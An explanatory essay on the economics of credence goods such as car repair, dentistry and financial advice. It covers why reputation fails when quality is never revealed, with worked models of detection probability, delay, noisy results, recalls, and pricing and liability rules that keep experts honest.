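# Credence goods: why reputation fails when quality is never revealed

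## Services whose quality the customer never learns, up to 1973

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot judge, even after using it, whether it was necessary or of the right quality. Medical treatment and car repair are the standard examples, and economists also count legal services, computer repair, financial advice and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city. In most of these markets, an expert, meaning the better-informed party, examines the problem, recommends a remedy and usually sells it too. The customer has to take the recommendation largely on trust.

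The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" in 1973, in a study of fraud and why competition between sellers fails to eliminate it. The usual check on a bad seller is reputation, because past work shapes what people believe about the seller, and future business depends on that belief. But customers can pass on only what they have learned, and in these markets they often learn very little.

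*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses the example of a leaking car radiator, where the fault lies either in a gasket or in the radiator itself. The driver knows only that her car is leaking. Suppose, using invented prices, that a new gasket costs the garage $40 to fit and sells for $60, while a new radiator costs $300 and sells for $450.

The mechanic can cheat her in three ways. He can fit a gasket when the car needs a radiator, so the leak stops for a few days and then returns. Economists call this undertreatment. He can fit a radiator when a gasket would have done, which is called overtreatment. The car runs, but $260 of extra parts and labor is wasted. Or he can overcharge her by fitting the gasket the car needs and billing her for a radiator. Overcharging wastes nothing at first, since the driver's extra $390 goes to the garage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer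 (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the waste comes later, when people who have paid too much in the past start to put off repairs and medical check-ups.

At these prices, the garage earns $20 from an honest gasket job, $150 from an unnecessary radiator replacement, and $410 from billing for a radiator it didn't install. So a garage that intends to cheat will overcharge if the driver cannot see what it did, and will overtreat only if she can. This is the reason for the old advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk, with which Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey. The old radiator in the trunk is good evidence that the mechanic replaced it, but the driver can't tell whether it needed replacing unless she knows how to inspect a radiator.

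Suppose a driver has no such part to look at. Her car runs well and the bill is for a radiator. There are three possibilities: the car needed a radiator and got one, it needed a gasket and got a radiator, or it needed a gasket and got a gasket. Only the first is honest, but she would recommend the garage to a friend in all three cases. Undertreatment is the form of cheating most likely to be discovered, but even then the evidence can mislead. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, which does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

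### The third class of goods

Three years before Darby and Karni, Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers can judge a search good by inspecting it before the purchase, but they learn the quality of an experience good by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes and wine as examples, and adds a class of ordinary goods, such as gasoline, whose properties everybody already knows. The effect of reputation is clearest with experience goods. The prospect of losing later sales discourages a winemaker from selling a bad bottle, provided that the drinker remembers the name and the winemaker cares about selling to her again.

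Darby and Karni added credence qualities, which, "although worthwhile, cannot be evaluated in normal use" (quoted in Simmons (2010), *Corporate Reform as a Credence Service*). The buyer may never find out whether these qualities are present, or may find out only at a price they would not sensibly pay.

Dulleck and colleagues describe a further difference from experience goods that explains why overtreatment goes unnoticed. Better wine is worth more to the drinker, who can taste the improvement, but a repair more extensive than the car needs adds no value. If *v* is the value of a working car and *p* is the price charged, the driver ends up with *v* − *p* when the repair is at least as extensive as the one her car needed, and with −*p* when it falls short. Replacing the radiator when the car needed only a gasket does not change *v*, so she pays more and feels no difference. Since she never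 knew which repair the car needed, she also cannot say which one she would have preferred at the posted prices.

### Why competition leaves some fraud in place

A driver's ignorance gives the mechanic much power only if a separate diagnosis is expensive. If it were cheap, the driver could get one from somebody who doesn't sell repairs and then shop around for the repair. Karni returned to the 1973 argument in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), where he and Chiu name two conditions that must hold together: the customer lacks expertise, and one firm can diagnose and repair more cheaply than two. A mechanic who has taken a gearbox apart to find the fault has already done much of the repair work, and a rival would have to take it apart again. In medicine, they note, a diagnosis may require an invasive procedure, which can make a second opinion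 practically unobtainable.

So the customer buys the advice and the remedy together, except where the law separates them, as when it bars doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. A seller who provides both decides how much the customer needs, and therefore partly sets demand, which in most markets is up to the buyer. Health economists call this supplier-induced demand.

If the gap in knowledge between seller and customer matters, well-informed customers should get less treatment. In a Swiss study that Emons cites, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major surgical operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family was. This suggests that the gap matters but doesn't prove it, because doctors' families may be healthier than average or may like surgery less.

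An honest garage has trouble winning customers from a dishonest one because drivers cannot tell the two apart. Both garages tell some people that they need a new radiator, and both send them home in cars that run. A driver can catch the dishonest garage by paying for another diagnosis, so a garage can pad its recommendations fairly safely up to the cost of that diagnosis. The "optimal amount" in the title of Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) makes sense because checking uses up resources too, and past some point one more check costs more than the fraud it would catch.

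How a seller cheats depends on how busy it is. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer read the 1973 paper, a firm with spare capacity does unnecessary work to keep its workers busy, while a firm with more customers than it can handle charges for work it has not done. The health economist Victor Fuchs provided some evidence on the first claim in 1978, when he estimated that, other things equal, a 10 percent higher ratio of surgeons to population goes with about 3 percent more operations. Underused surgeons may be recommending more surgery, but surgeons may also settle where patients want operations. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how well Fuchs's estimate accounts for differences in patient demand.

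Darby and Karni's paper had no formal model of this, as Chiu and Karni note, and their own paper supplies one. Two garages post the same hourly price and differ only in the length of their queues. Customers differ in their patience and in what a second visit costs them. A garage is paid only if it fixes the problem, so it can cheat only by prescribing more hours than the job needs. Chiu and Karni prove that this market has no fraud-free equilibrium, meaning no stable state in which every garage prescribes honestly, and that the amount of fraud depends on the queues. Intuitively, if all garages were honest, no driver would pay to have a diagnosis checked, so a garage with spare time could add a few hours without anyone noticing.

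This model leaves out reputation by assuming that customers care about the length of a garage's queue and not about which garage it is. The result therefore cannot show whether repeat business would keep the garages honest.

Darby and Karni had already discussed repeat custom under the name "client relationship", and Karni (2022), in *Preventive-Service Fraud in Credence Good Markets*, builds it into a model of dental check-ups and routine car maintenance, where the provider warns of problems the customer has not noticed. Karni quotes a former dental hygienist who recalled patients arriving with plans for eight fillings in healthy teeth. Each dentist in the model has loyal patients, who return for every check-up and bring in future fees. A patient whose dentist recommends preventive work can accept or pay another dentist for a second opinion. She returns to her own dentist if the two agree,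 but leaves for good if the second finds nothing wrong. The second dentist therefore has an incentive to tell the truth, because contradicting a false diagnosis wins the patient.

Let *g* be the value of the unnecessary work to the dentist, *V* the value of the patient's future custom, and *q* the chance that she asks another dentist. A false recommendation brings in *g* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *V* with probability *q*, so it is profitable whenever (1 − *q*)*g* is greater than *qV*. Suppose that the work is worth four hours' fees and the patient's future custom is worth twenty. Cheating is then profitable as long as fewer than one patient in six would ask another dentist. A more valuable patient lowers that threshold, so loyalty protects her, but Karni concludes that fraud remains prevalent and that loyalty mitigates it only "somewhat".

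Only the risk of another diagnosis restrains the dentist here. The long record of visits provides no check, because a patient would see twenty years of sound teeth whether all of her fillings had been necessary or none had.

In Karni's model, dentists also never make mistakes, so any disagreement between them proves fraud. Real dentists can disagree in good faith. Simmons, a law professor, distinguishes fraudulent experts from incompetent ones because the remedies differ. A fraudulent expert only has to stop, while an incompetent one has to improve. The customer usually cannot tell which kind she is dealing with, because she sees the same unnecessary filling in both cases. Much of the economic literature uses "fraud" for both, although the word describes the recommendation more reliably than the motive.

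### Two meanings of one term

Darby and Karni's wording allows two readings, and a separate literature has grown from each. Schwarz (2020), in *Credence Goods*, quotes their remark that somebody who rents specialized knowledge can judge "only the results and not the procedure". In the car repair, for example, the driver sees whether the leak has stopped but doesn't know what the car needed, or perhaps what the mechanic did. Dulleck and colleagues adopt this meaning, and "expert service" is a convenient name for it.

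The phrase about qualities that nobody can evaluate in normal use better fits organic food. The shopper knows what she wants but cannot tell, even after eating it, whether she got it. Dulleck and colleagues also mention tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods and electricity from low-emission plants. Some economists call these label goods, since the shopper has only the label to rely on. Overtreatment hardly arises with a label good, because there is no diagnosis to falsify. The natural way to cheat is to sell the cheap version at the price of the expensive one.

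Reputation works very differently for expert services and label goods. Customers of an expert service build up a partial track record of whose problems were solved, which can expose a good deal of undertreatment but leaves overtreatment and overcharging mostly hidden. Customers of a label good build up no track record, however many of them there are and however freely they talk, so any pressure on sellers to be honest has to come from somebody who inspects the farm or the fishing boat.

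The table below shows what a customer normally knows after the service in five cases. Customers nearly always know how much they paid, so the price column covers whether they know if the charge was right for what the expert supplied.

| | Need | Treatment | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride in a strange city | Knows the destination, not the shortest route | Sees the route, cannot recognize a detour | Sees the fare, may miss an invented surcharge | Known: she arrives |
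| Dental filling | Unknown | Mostly known | Mostly known | The tooth is fine, as it might have been anyway |
| Appendix operation | Unknown | Known: the appendix is gone | Hard to judge | Recovers, whether or not the organ was diseased |
| Organic food | Known: she chose it | Unknown | Unknown, since it depends on the treatment | Nothing to notice |
| Long-range advice | Unknown or disputed | Known: she has the advice itself | Fee known, the adviser's commission perhaps not | Late, mixed with other causes, or never seen |

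Long-range advice fits neither meaning neatly. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer count financial advice among credence goods because the adviser knows more than the client about which product suits her and may earn a commission on the wrong one. A client who chooses a pension plan at thirty is in much the same position as a buyer of organic food until the plan pays out at sixty-five. Even then she sees only one outcome, shaped partly by the markets, and doesn't learn what another plan would have paid. Simmons makes a similar case about corporate law reforms. Companies and shareholders struggle to tell what a reform has done, at least in the short term, so lawmakers can collect political credit for a superficial one.

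People now ask AI systems long-range questions like these, often without being able to judge the answer or wait for its result. How far a track record can discipline such a system depends on which columns of the table its users or overseers can fill in.

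## What a reputation needs to observe: theory of 1981 to 2004

Economists appealed to reputation long before they modeled it. Adam Smith noted in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than many workers of equal or greater skill because customers trusted them with precious metals, and he said much the same of physicians and lawyers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, quote the passage as an early version of their own argument that a high price can keep sellers honest by giving them something to lose.

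Their model removes every reason for honesty except reputation. No court enforces promises, and managers care only about money. Quality is something that would be hard to prove to a judge, such as the taste of a hamburger. The hamburger is an experience good, and every other buyer has heard about a bad one by the next round of sales. Nobody forgets, and a firm that has cheated cannot return to the industry under a new name.

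Even under these conditions, firms would cheat at ordinary competitive prices. Competition pushes the price of a good hamburger down to what it costs to make, so an honest firm earns no profit on future sales and loses nothing if cheating drives buyers away. Buyers who know the firm's costs can work this out. They refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality they can check in advance, so nobody makes good hamburgers. Klein and Leffler point out that this market contains no fraud, unlike the one Darby and Karni described, because no buyer expects more than she gets.

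The remedy is a price above cost, so that each honest sale earns a profit and a firm that cheats loses all its later profits. Klein and Leffler call this premium "protection money" that consumers pay. A higher price also makes cheating more lucrative, since a cheat collects the premium too and will want to sell as much as possible while it lasts. But an honest firm collects the premium every period, not just once. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a large enough premium deters cheating unless a cheating firm could expand its output more than about twentyfold.

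These profits attract rivals, but the rivals cannot compete by charging less, because buyers in the model treat a lower price as a sign that the seller means to cheat. Instead, they spend money on things that would be worthless if their customers left, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one store. This spending uses up the profit and also serves as collateral. On this account, even an advertisement with no information in it can reassure buyers, because it shows that the firm has spent money it can recover only if customers keep buying.

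Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result in a different way. A new seller has no reputation, so it must at first sell good products at the price of bad ones, and the later premium repays that early loss. The premium must also exceed what the seller could gain by cutting quality "before buyers catch on". Both results therefore depend on buyers noticing the cut, and it is possible to calculate how often and how soon they must do so.

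### How often customers must catch a cheat

Suppose that an honest seller earns *r* per period and that cheating adds *g* to profit in the period it happens. The seller values a dollar next period at *d* dollars today, where *d* is the discount factor and is below 1. The more patient the seller, the closer *d* is to 1.

A seller who stays honest forever earns *r* + *dr* + *d*²*r* and so on, which adds up to *r*/(1 − *d*). With *r* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the total is 10. Of this, 1 arrives now and the other 9, which is *dr*/(1 − *d*), depends on customers coming back.

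Now let the seller cheat. Customers discover the cheat at once with probability *q*, and if they do, they all leave for good. The seller gains *g* for certain and loses the future profits with probability *q*. Honesty is worthwhile when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × *dr*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*, or, rearranged, *q* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*)/(*rd*).

If a seller gains 4 by cheating and risks a future worth 9, customers must catch at least 4/9 of cases, or about 44 percent, to deter cheating. A seller who plans to cheat in every period faces the same threshold.

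The more patient the seller, the lower the threshold. At *d* = 0.99, customers need to catch only 4 percent of cheats, and at *d* = 0.999 only 0.4 percent. This is why reputation can work well for a firm that expects to be in business for decades, even if few of its customers are attentive. But if *q* is zero, the condition fails for every *d* below 1, because the left side is zero and the right side is positive. Cheating then puts none of the seller's future profits at risk, however much the seller values them. Raising the price does not help either. A larger *r* makes the future more valuable and so lowers the threshold, but never to zero.

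A single expert can face very different values of *q* for different kinds of cheating. When a garage fits a gasket to a car that needs a radiator, *q* may be close to 1, because the leak soon returns. When it fits an unnecessary radiator, *q* depends entirely on sources other than the driver's own experience, such as second opinions like those in Karni's dental model. So the high fees that Smith thought necessary for physicians can discourage botched operations without discouraging unnecessary ones.

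### How soon they must catch it

Delay weakens reputation in a different way. Suppose that every cheat comes to light, but only *T* periods after the seller starts cheating. Comparing the gain from only one cheat with the profits lost after discovery suggests that, with the numbers above, the seller would stay honest with a delay of up to eight periods.

That calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the seller cheats only once. After the first cheat, discovery is already on its way, and further cheats cost nothing extra. The seller will therefore cheat in every period until customers find out. This brings in *r* + *g* for *T* periods and nothing after that, a total of (*r* + *g*)(1 − *d*^*T*)/(1 − *d*). Honesty is worthwhile if *r*/(1 − *d*) is at least as large, which simplifies to

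*d*^*T* ≥ *g*/(*r* + *g*).

With *g* = 4 and *r* = 1, the right side is 0.8. The left side is 0.9 with a delay of one period and 0.81 with a delay of two, so the seller stays honest in both cases, though only just in the second. With a delay of three, the left side falls to 0.73 and the seller cheats. An honest seller earns 10, while a cheat earns 5 if customers discover the cheating after one period, 9.5 after two and about 13.6 after three.

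*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of the 1983 article, derives the same relationships more generally, as price premiums. The premium is inversely proportional to the chance that buyers observe quality, and it grows like compound interest with the length of the lag. The table restates these conditions as the honest profit per period needed to deter cheating that adds 4, when *d* is 0.9.

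| Chance of immediate discovery | Profit needed | Delay before certain discovery | Profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 | 1 period | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 2 periods | 0.94 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 3 periods | 1.5 |
| 1% | 44 | 10 periods | 7.5 |
| 0% | No amount is enough | 30 periods | 90 |

The lower rows matter in practice because customers would refuse to pay such premiums long before they became infinite. Similarly, Klein and Leffler point out that buyers will settle for the minimum quality if the premium is more than the extra quality is worth to them. So reputation can fail even where a seller's misconduct can be discovered, if it is discovered rarely or late.

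Whether a delay is long depends on the length of a period. Shapiro defines a period as the time it takes to produce the good, which for a builder might be one building. Less frequent sales have the same effect as a higher interest rate, because the seller waits longer for the next payment. Buyers may be unable to judge some features, such as safety, even after the purchase. He thinks guarantees only partly solve this problem, since a washing machine that its buyer expects to last ten years may come with a one-year guarantee. For a pension plan, or an AI system's advice on preparing for old age, the wait could be longer than the time over which the adviser cares about its reputation.

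Shapiro's model also suggests that a legal minimum quality standard can help without improving anyone's information. The standard limits how much a seller can save by cheating, which reduces *g* and with it the premium. Buyers who want high quality gain, while those who would have liked a cheap, low-quality product lose that option. When *q* is zero, though, reputation does not keep quality above the legal minimum, however high that minimum is.

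### A known last period

Everything so far assumes that there is always another sale to lose. If everybody knows a mechanic will retire at the end of the year, customers cannot punish cheating on the last job, even if they are certain to discover it. They expect to be cheated, so they pay only for minimum quality. But then honesty on the second-to-last job earns no reward either, so the mechanic cheats there too. Klein and Leffler follow this reasoning back to the first period and conclude that no premium, however large, would sustain high quality.

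This problem is separate from hidden quality. A hamburger seller about to retire has it even though every customer can taste the hamburger. A garage that will stay open forever doesn't have it, but can still overtreat. Reputation also doesn't require the same customer to return. A taxi driver who may never see a tourist again still has a reason to be honest if the tourist can recognize a detour and tell the next one.

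The argument fails only when people know the date of the last period. Klein and Leffler argue that a premium can still work if people know only that the business will close some day. In the example, a 5 percent chance of closing after each period would weaken reputation but not destroy it. The effective discount factor would fall from 0.9 to 0.855, and the condition for honesty would require customers to catch 68 percent of cheats instead of 44 percent.

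Two papers published side by side in 1982 found another way around the last-period problem and gave economists their second classic account of reputation. Both start from a puzzle that the game theorist Reinhard Selten had posed about a chain store. The chain has a branch in each of, say, twenty towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can respond with a price war, which hurts both sides, or share the market. It seems the chain should fight early rivals to deter later ones. But in the twentieth town there is no later rival to deter, so the chain will share. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the nineteenth town would deter no one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

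Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, add a small doubt about the chain, which might be a rare "strong" type that profits from a price war or enjoys it. Rivals cannot see the type, but they see every earlier fight and retreat, and they use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to revise their beliefs. If the chain shares the market even once, rivals learn that it is the ordinary, "weak" type, and every later rival opens a shop. A weak chain therefore imitates a strong one as long as enough towns remain. In one example, rivals think there is only one chance in a thousand that the chain is strong, yet they stay out until about ten towns are left.

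Near the end, the weak chain sometimes gives way, so a fight becomes evidence that the chain is strong. In an example where rivals start with a one in ten belief that the chain is strong, a price war in the third-to-last town raises that belief to one in four. If the rival stays out, there is no fight to observe, and "nothing is learned about the monopolist", as Kreps and Wilson put it.

The companion paper, Milgrom and Roberts (1982), *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, supposes instead that the chain might follow a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. It defines a player's reputation as the beliefs that others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behavior. In Klein and Leffler's account, by contrast, buyers have no doubt about a seller's character. They know that every firm would cheat if cheating were profitable, so they trust a firm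 only when its incentives favor honesty.

The chain-store story is about frightening rivals, but it adapts easily to customers. The strong type becomes a mechanic who would never cheat, and the weak type one who cheats when it is worthwhile. If drivers could see every dishonest repair, the first cheat would expose a weak mechanic, so he would behave honestly for most of his career, even if only a few mechanics were the strong type.

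### Evidence that fits both kinds of seller

In the two 1982 models, each rival knows exactly what the chain did in every earlier town, but drivers cannot see every dishonest repair. Bayes' rule shows what happens when customers of a credence good use the results they can see instead.

In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds that a seller is honest by the probability of the evidence if the seller is honest, divided by its probability if the seller is dishonest. Suppose a driver thinks a garage is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Suppose also that 95 percent of cars from an honest garage are still running well a month later, compared with 70 percent from a dishonest garage that undertreats. Each report of a car still running well then multiplies the odds of honesty by 95/70, or about 1.36. After ten independent reports of this kind, the odds are about 21 to 1, and the driver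 can be fairly confident that the garage is honest.

If the dishonest garage overtreats instead, its cars also run well 95 percent of the time. Each good report now multiplies the odds by 95/95 and each bad report by 5/5, so neither changes them. The odds are still even after ten reports or ten thousand. Collecting more reviews does not help, and neither does making sure they are truthful, because reviewers know only whether their cars run well, which is equally likely with either garage.

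This agrees with the calculation for *q* = 0 and explains why the remedy of the 1982 papers fails here. In the chain-store game, a weak chain can get the track record of a strong one only by fighting price wars, so imitation costs it money and changes its conduct. The overtreating mechanic gets the track record of an honest one without losing money or changing his conduct, because customers see the same results from both. Even if half the garages in town were always honest, the others would have no reason to copy them.

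This argument applies only to the evidence that the driver uses. If drivers compared what garages had recommended, and not just how the repairs turned out, a garage that replaced nine leaking radiators in ten would stand out from one that replaced three in ten. That difference could be evidence of overtreatment if the two garages saw similar cars. But garages would then have a reason to worry about how their recommendations looked, which can make even an honest expert behave worse.

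### Noisy results

In most expert services, the results reveal only a little about quality, since a patient can get worse after the right treatment or better after the wrong one. *Reputation and product quality* (Rogerson, 1980) had already allowed for buyers who misjudge quality even after consuming the good. The honesty condition needs a small addition to cover such errors.

Suppose that customers sometimes blame an honest seller for a bad result, with probability *f* per period, and leave just as they would leave a cheat. Honesty now has to be worthwhile even though it does not guarantee a future. Cheating raises the chance of losing customers only from *f* to *q*, and the future at stake is itself worth less. The condition becomes

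*q* − *f* ≥ *g*(1 − *d* + *df*)/(*rd*).

With the same numbers as before and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, customers must catch 69 percent of cheats to keep the seller honest, up from 44 percent. If they wrongly blame honest sellers more than about 11 percent of the time, even catching every cheat is not enough. The seller's incentive to be honest comes from the difference between *q* and *f*. If patients complain as often after necessary operations as after unnecessary ones, a surgeon has no incentive to operate only when necessary, even if complaints drive many patients away.

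Customers in this example are unforgiving, and they would do better to wait for a pattern of bad results. Game theorists have asked how much such patience can help. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson 2003, published in *Econometrica* in 2004) begins with an example that is easy to read as a market. A seller earns 2 per period for honest work when customers trust it, 3 for cheating a trusting customer, and 1 for cheating a wary one. Customers see only whether the result was good.

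Suppose 90 percent of honest jobs and 50 percent of dishonest ones turn out well. If customers know that the seller is purely self-interested, even a very patient seller can average at most 1.75, not 2, because some of the punishment that keeps it honest falls on honest work that went badly. As the success rate of dishonest work rises from 50 percent toward 80, this maximum falls toward 1, what the seller earns without trust.

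A little doubt about the seller's type helps here too. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1992 that if there is some chance, however small, that the seller is committed to honest work, then a sufficiently patient seller can expect an average close to 2 from the start of the relationship. By working honestly for long enough, the seller can build a record that a cheat would be very unlikely to produce. The proof depends on honest and dishonest work producing results with different frequencies. When they do, customers can still learn despite the noise, but more slowly.

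Cripps and colleagues show that a reputation of this kind cannot last. Once customers are almost certain that the seller is the committed type, one bad result hardly changes their minds, since they put it down to bad luck. An ordinary seller can therefore put in less effort with little harm to its reputation, and sooner or later it will. But the bad results accumulate, and over a long enough time customers almost surely learn that the seller is ordinary. After that, they no longer trust it to do better than its incentives allow.

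The ordinary seller cannot avoid this by always working honestly, because customers in the model understand its incentives. If they expected both types to work honestly in every period, they could learn nothing about the seller's type from any result, good or bad. Their beliefs would then stay fixed, and an ordinary seller would have no reason to work honestly. In the simplest version of the game, therefore, the ordinary type must cheat with positive probability in every period, which eventually reveals its type.

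The two results are compatible. Fudenberg and Levine hold the customers' initial doubt fixed and consider increasingly patient sellers, for whom the good early years make up most of the total value. Cripps and colleagues study what happens in the distant future when the seller's patience is fixed, which matters to anyone dealing with a long-established seller. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputation needs some way to renew the doubt about types. For example, a garage might be able to change hands without its customers noticing. Customers would then keep paying attention to recent results, because a good record from ten years ago might belong to a previous owner.

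A reputation can decay this way only if customers can learn how the seller has behaved. Cripps and colleagues assume that customers with enough observations could work this out from the frequency of good and bad results. An overtreating mechanic's customers could not, so they never find anything to hold against him and his reputation never fades.

### Product recalls

Car safety shows how reputation can work when someone makes hidden defects public. A driver usually cannot tell whether an ignition switch or a brake part is dangerous, and for most drivers the part never fails. But when the maker recalls the car, buyers and investors hear about the defect, including owners whose cars work.

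Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, estimates what a reputation is worth. In his model, buyers cannot share their experiences, so a firm's reputation consists entirely of its public record of defects. More careful work makes a defect less likely. After a recall, the firm's price and value fall, then recover gradually until the next one. Firms with long clean records take the most care because they have the most to lose.

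Jovanovic fits the model to about 48,000 observations of American vehicle recalls from 1978 to 2007, together with findings from earlier studies of share prices. One of these studies, from 1985, found that a recalling firm lost twelve times as much in stock-market value as the recall cost. He interprets the excess as lost reputation. For his main estimates he uses a more cautious multiple of six, and concludes that reputation made up about 8.3 percent of the value of firms in the industry.

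That figure depends on why investors mark a firm down. Jovanovic acknowledges that they may also expect further recalls, or suspect that the firm's other products have the same weaknesses. Neither reaction requires customers to think less of the firm. He cites more direct evidence from a study of carmakers' sales, in which firms with a better reputation for quality lost more sales after a recall than firms with a poor one. This is what should happen if their better reputation had been earning them money.

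Even when defects become public, reputation leaves much of the problem unsolved. Jovanovic estimates that consumers' welfare was about a quarter of what it would have been if they could have written contracts for quality. Recalls are too rare, and too loosely tied to how careful a firm has been, for the market's punishment to be sufficient. He calculates that a tax on each recall equal to roughly 60 percent of an average firm's value, combined with a steady subsidy to keep firms in business, would cut recalls by about 90 percent. The size of the gain depends on particular assumptions about demand and the cost of taking care, so it is a rough guide at best.

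On average, recalls in these data came a little over four years after manufacture began. If a period is a year and *d* is 0.95, the delay condition implies that a four-year wait keeps a seller honest as long as cheating adds less than about 4.4 times the honest profit. With a ten-year wait, the limit drops to about 1.5 times. Firms have some control over this delay because they are often the first to know about a defect. General Motors knew about its faulty ignition switches for more than a decade before it recalled the cars, and later paid a fine of $900 million. During those years its customers, like the driver with the unnecessary radiator, did not know that anything was wrong, so the defect did not hurt its reputation.

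## Pricing, liability and second opinions in models of 1987 to 2006

From the late 1980s, economists looked for ways to keep experts honest that do not depend on what customers learn afterwards. In their models, prices, legal duties or the threat of a second opinion change what an expert gains by cheating. The early models seemed to contradict one another, because some predicted widespread fraud and others none. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed in 2006 that most of them are versions of a single game.

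In this game, a customer has a problem that is either minor or serious. She knows how likely each kind is but not which one she has. The expert posts prices for a cheap treatment and an expensive one, and she decides whether to visit him. If she does, he diagnoses the problem, treats it and bills her. The expensive treatment solves both kinds of problem, and the cheap one solves only the minor kind.

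Dulleck and colleagues later chose numbers for a laboratory version of the game, and students and, more recently, language models have played versions of it. The problem is serious with probability 0.5. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. The treatments cost the expert 2 and 6, prices are whole numbers, and each side gets 1.6 if the customer stays away.

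If the expert always gives the right treatment, the customer gets 10 and the expert's costs average 4, so the visit creates a value of 6 for them to share. Always giving the expensive treatment creates a value of 4. Always giving the cheap one solves only half the problems and creates a value of 3, which is less than the 3.2 they get in total if they don't trade.

### One seller under four rules

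Suppose a single seller cares only about money, and the customer knows the seller's costs and can work out what he will do.

Without liability or verifiability, the seller can provide the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one, so he always does. The customer expects a benefit of 5 and will pay at most 3. That would leave the seller with 1, which is less than he gets by not trading, so no trade takes place.

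The market would not collapse if a solved problem were worth 20. The cheap treatment would then be worth 10 on average and the seller could charge 8, but half the customers' problems would remain unsolved.

Under liability, the seller has to solve the customer's problem. He still has no reason to overtreat, because he can bill for the expensive treatment without supplying it. He therefore gives the right treatment and always charges the higher price. The customer is sure of a solution and will pay up to 8, which leaves the seller an average profit of 4.

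Under verifiability, the seller must bill for the treatment he supplied, so he supplies whichever one has the larger mark-up. The expensive treatment costs him 4 more than the cheap one. If the prices differ by less than 4, he undertreats, and if they differ by more, he overtreats. The customer can infer this from the prices, so she will pay at most 3 when she expects the cheap treatment and at most 8 when she expects the expensive one, which would earn him 1 or 2 respectively. If he instead charges equal mark-up prices of 6 and 10, he earns 4 on either treatment and gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. The customer then expects honest treatment and is willing to pay an average of 8 for it.

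When both rules apply, only overtreatment is left to prevent, and a seller has no reason to overtreat if the mark-up on the expensive treatment is no larger than the mark-up on the cheap one. Taxi fares work roughly this way. The meter shows what the driver supplied, and the passenger pays on arrival. The fixed charge at the start of each ride makes short trips relatively profitable, so a busy driver would rather find a new passenger than take a detour.

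| Rule | Prices, cheap and expensive | Seller's conduct | Seller's average profit | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No trade | None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Liability | Any lower price, and 8 | Right treatment, always bills 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Verifiability | 6 and 10 | Right treatment, correct bill | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 6 and 10, 7 and 9, or 8 and 8 | Right treatment, correct bill | 4 | 2 |

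The seller benefits from setting prices that don't encourage him to cheat. Customers foresee any cheating that his prices would encourage and pay less, so he bears the cost himself. If several sellers compete, customers get most of the gain, but liability or verifiability still leads to the right treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove the general result for customers who are all alike and who stay with the expert who diagnosed them. Under these conditions, either liability or verifiability alone solves the problem at no cost, even if expert and customer never meet again.

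### Liability and proof of failure

Liability works only if someone can establish that a treatment failed. A badly repaired car may run for months, so a longer warranty would catch more bad repairs, but it would also make the garage pay for unrelated breakdowns and give the owner less reason to look after the car. In medicine, the right treatment sometimes fails, and some illnesses have no adequate treatment. A court also cannot easily check whether a patient is still in pain, so either side may lie about the result.

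Charging one price for everything insures owners against having a serious problem, and the economist Curtis Taylor showed in 1995 that owners with such insurance may neglect maintenance. American health maintenance organizations use a similar pricing scheme, providing care for a fixed fee per member. They save money by avoiding unnecessary treatment, but they save more by withholding necessary treatment if patients cannot hold them to account. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that members often complained of undertreatment, and that the organizations had sometimes obtained legal relief from liability.

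When the result is never seen, nobody can enforce a duty to solve the problem. Without verifiability as well, the seller supplies the cheap treatment whatever the customer needs, as in the top row of the table. That row assumes that customers can at least tell whether they received some treatment. If they cannot, the expert's best choice is to do nothing and send a bill, and the market collapses however high *v* is.

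### Prices that make honesty costless

The garage repairing the leaking car could also charge equal mark-ups. At the invented prices used earlier, it earned $20 on a gasket and $150 on a radiator. If it charged $125 for a gasket and $385 for a radiator, it would earn $85 on each. If half the cars needed a radiator, its average profit would not change, but it would have no reason to recommend an unnecessary one.

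In Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, a sound product can fail and a faulty one can keep working, so customers never learn whether a repair was necessary. They can still judge the expert by his incentives, which they infer from his prices and how busy he is.

Each expert in this model commits to a fixed number of hours and divides them between diagnosis and repair. Suppose an inspection takes one hour and a repair takes four. If a garage charges $60 for an inspection and $240 for a repair, it earns $60 an hour from both. As long as it has more customers than it can serve, it gains nothing by repairing sound cars or ignoring faults. If it charges $300 for a repair, it earns $75 an hour from repairs and will repair every car it inspects. If it charges $200, it earns only $50 an hour from repairs and will skip necessary ones to make time for inspections.

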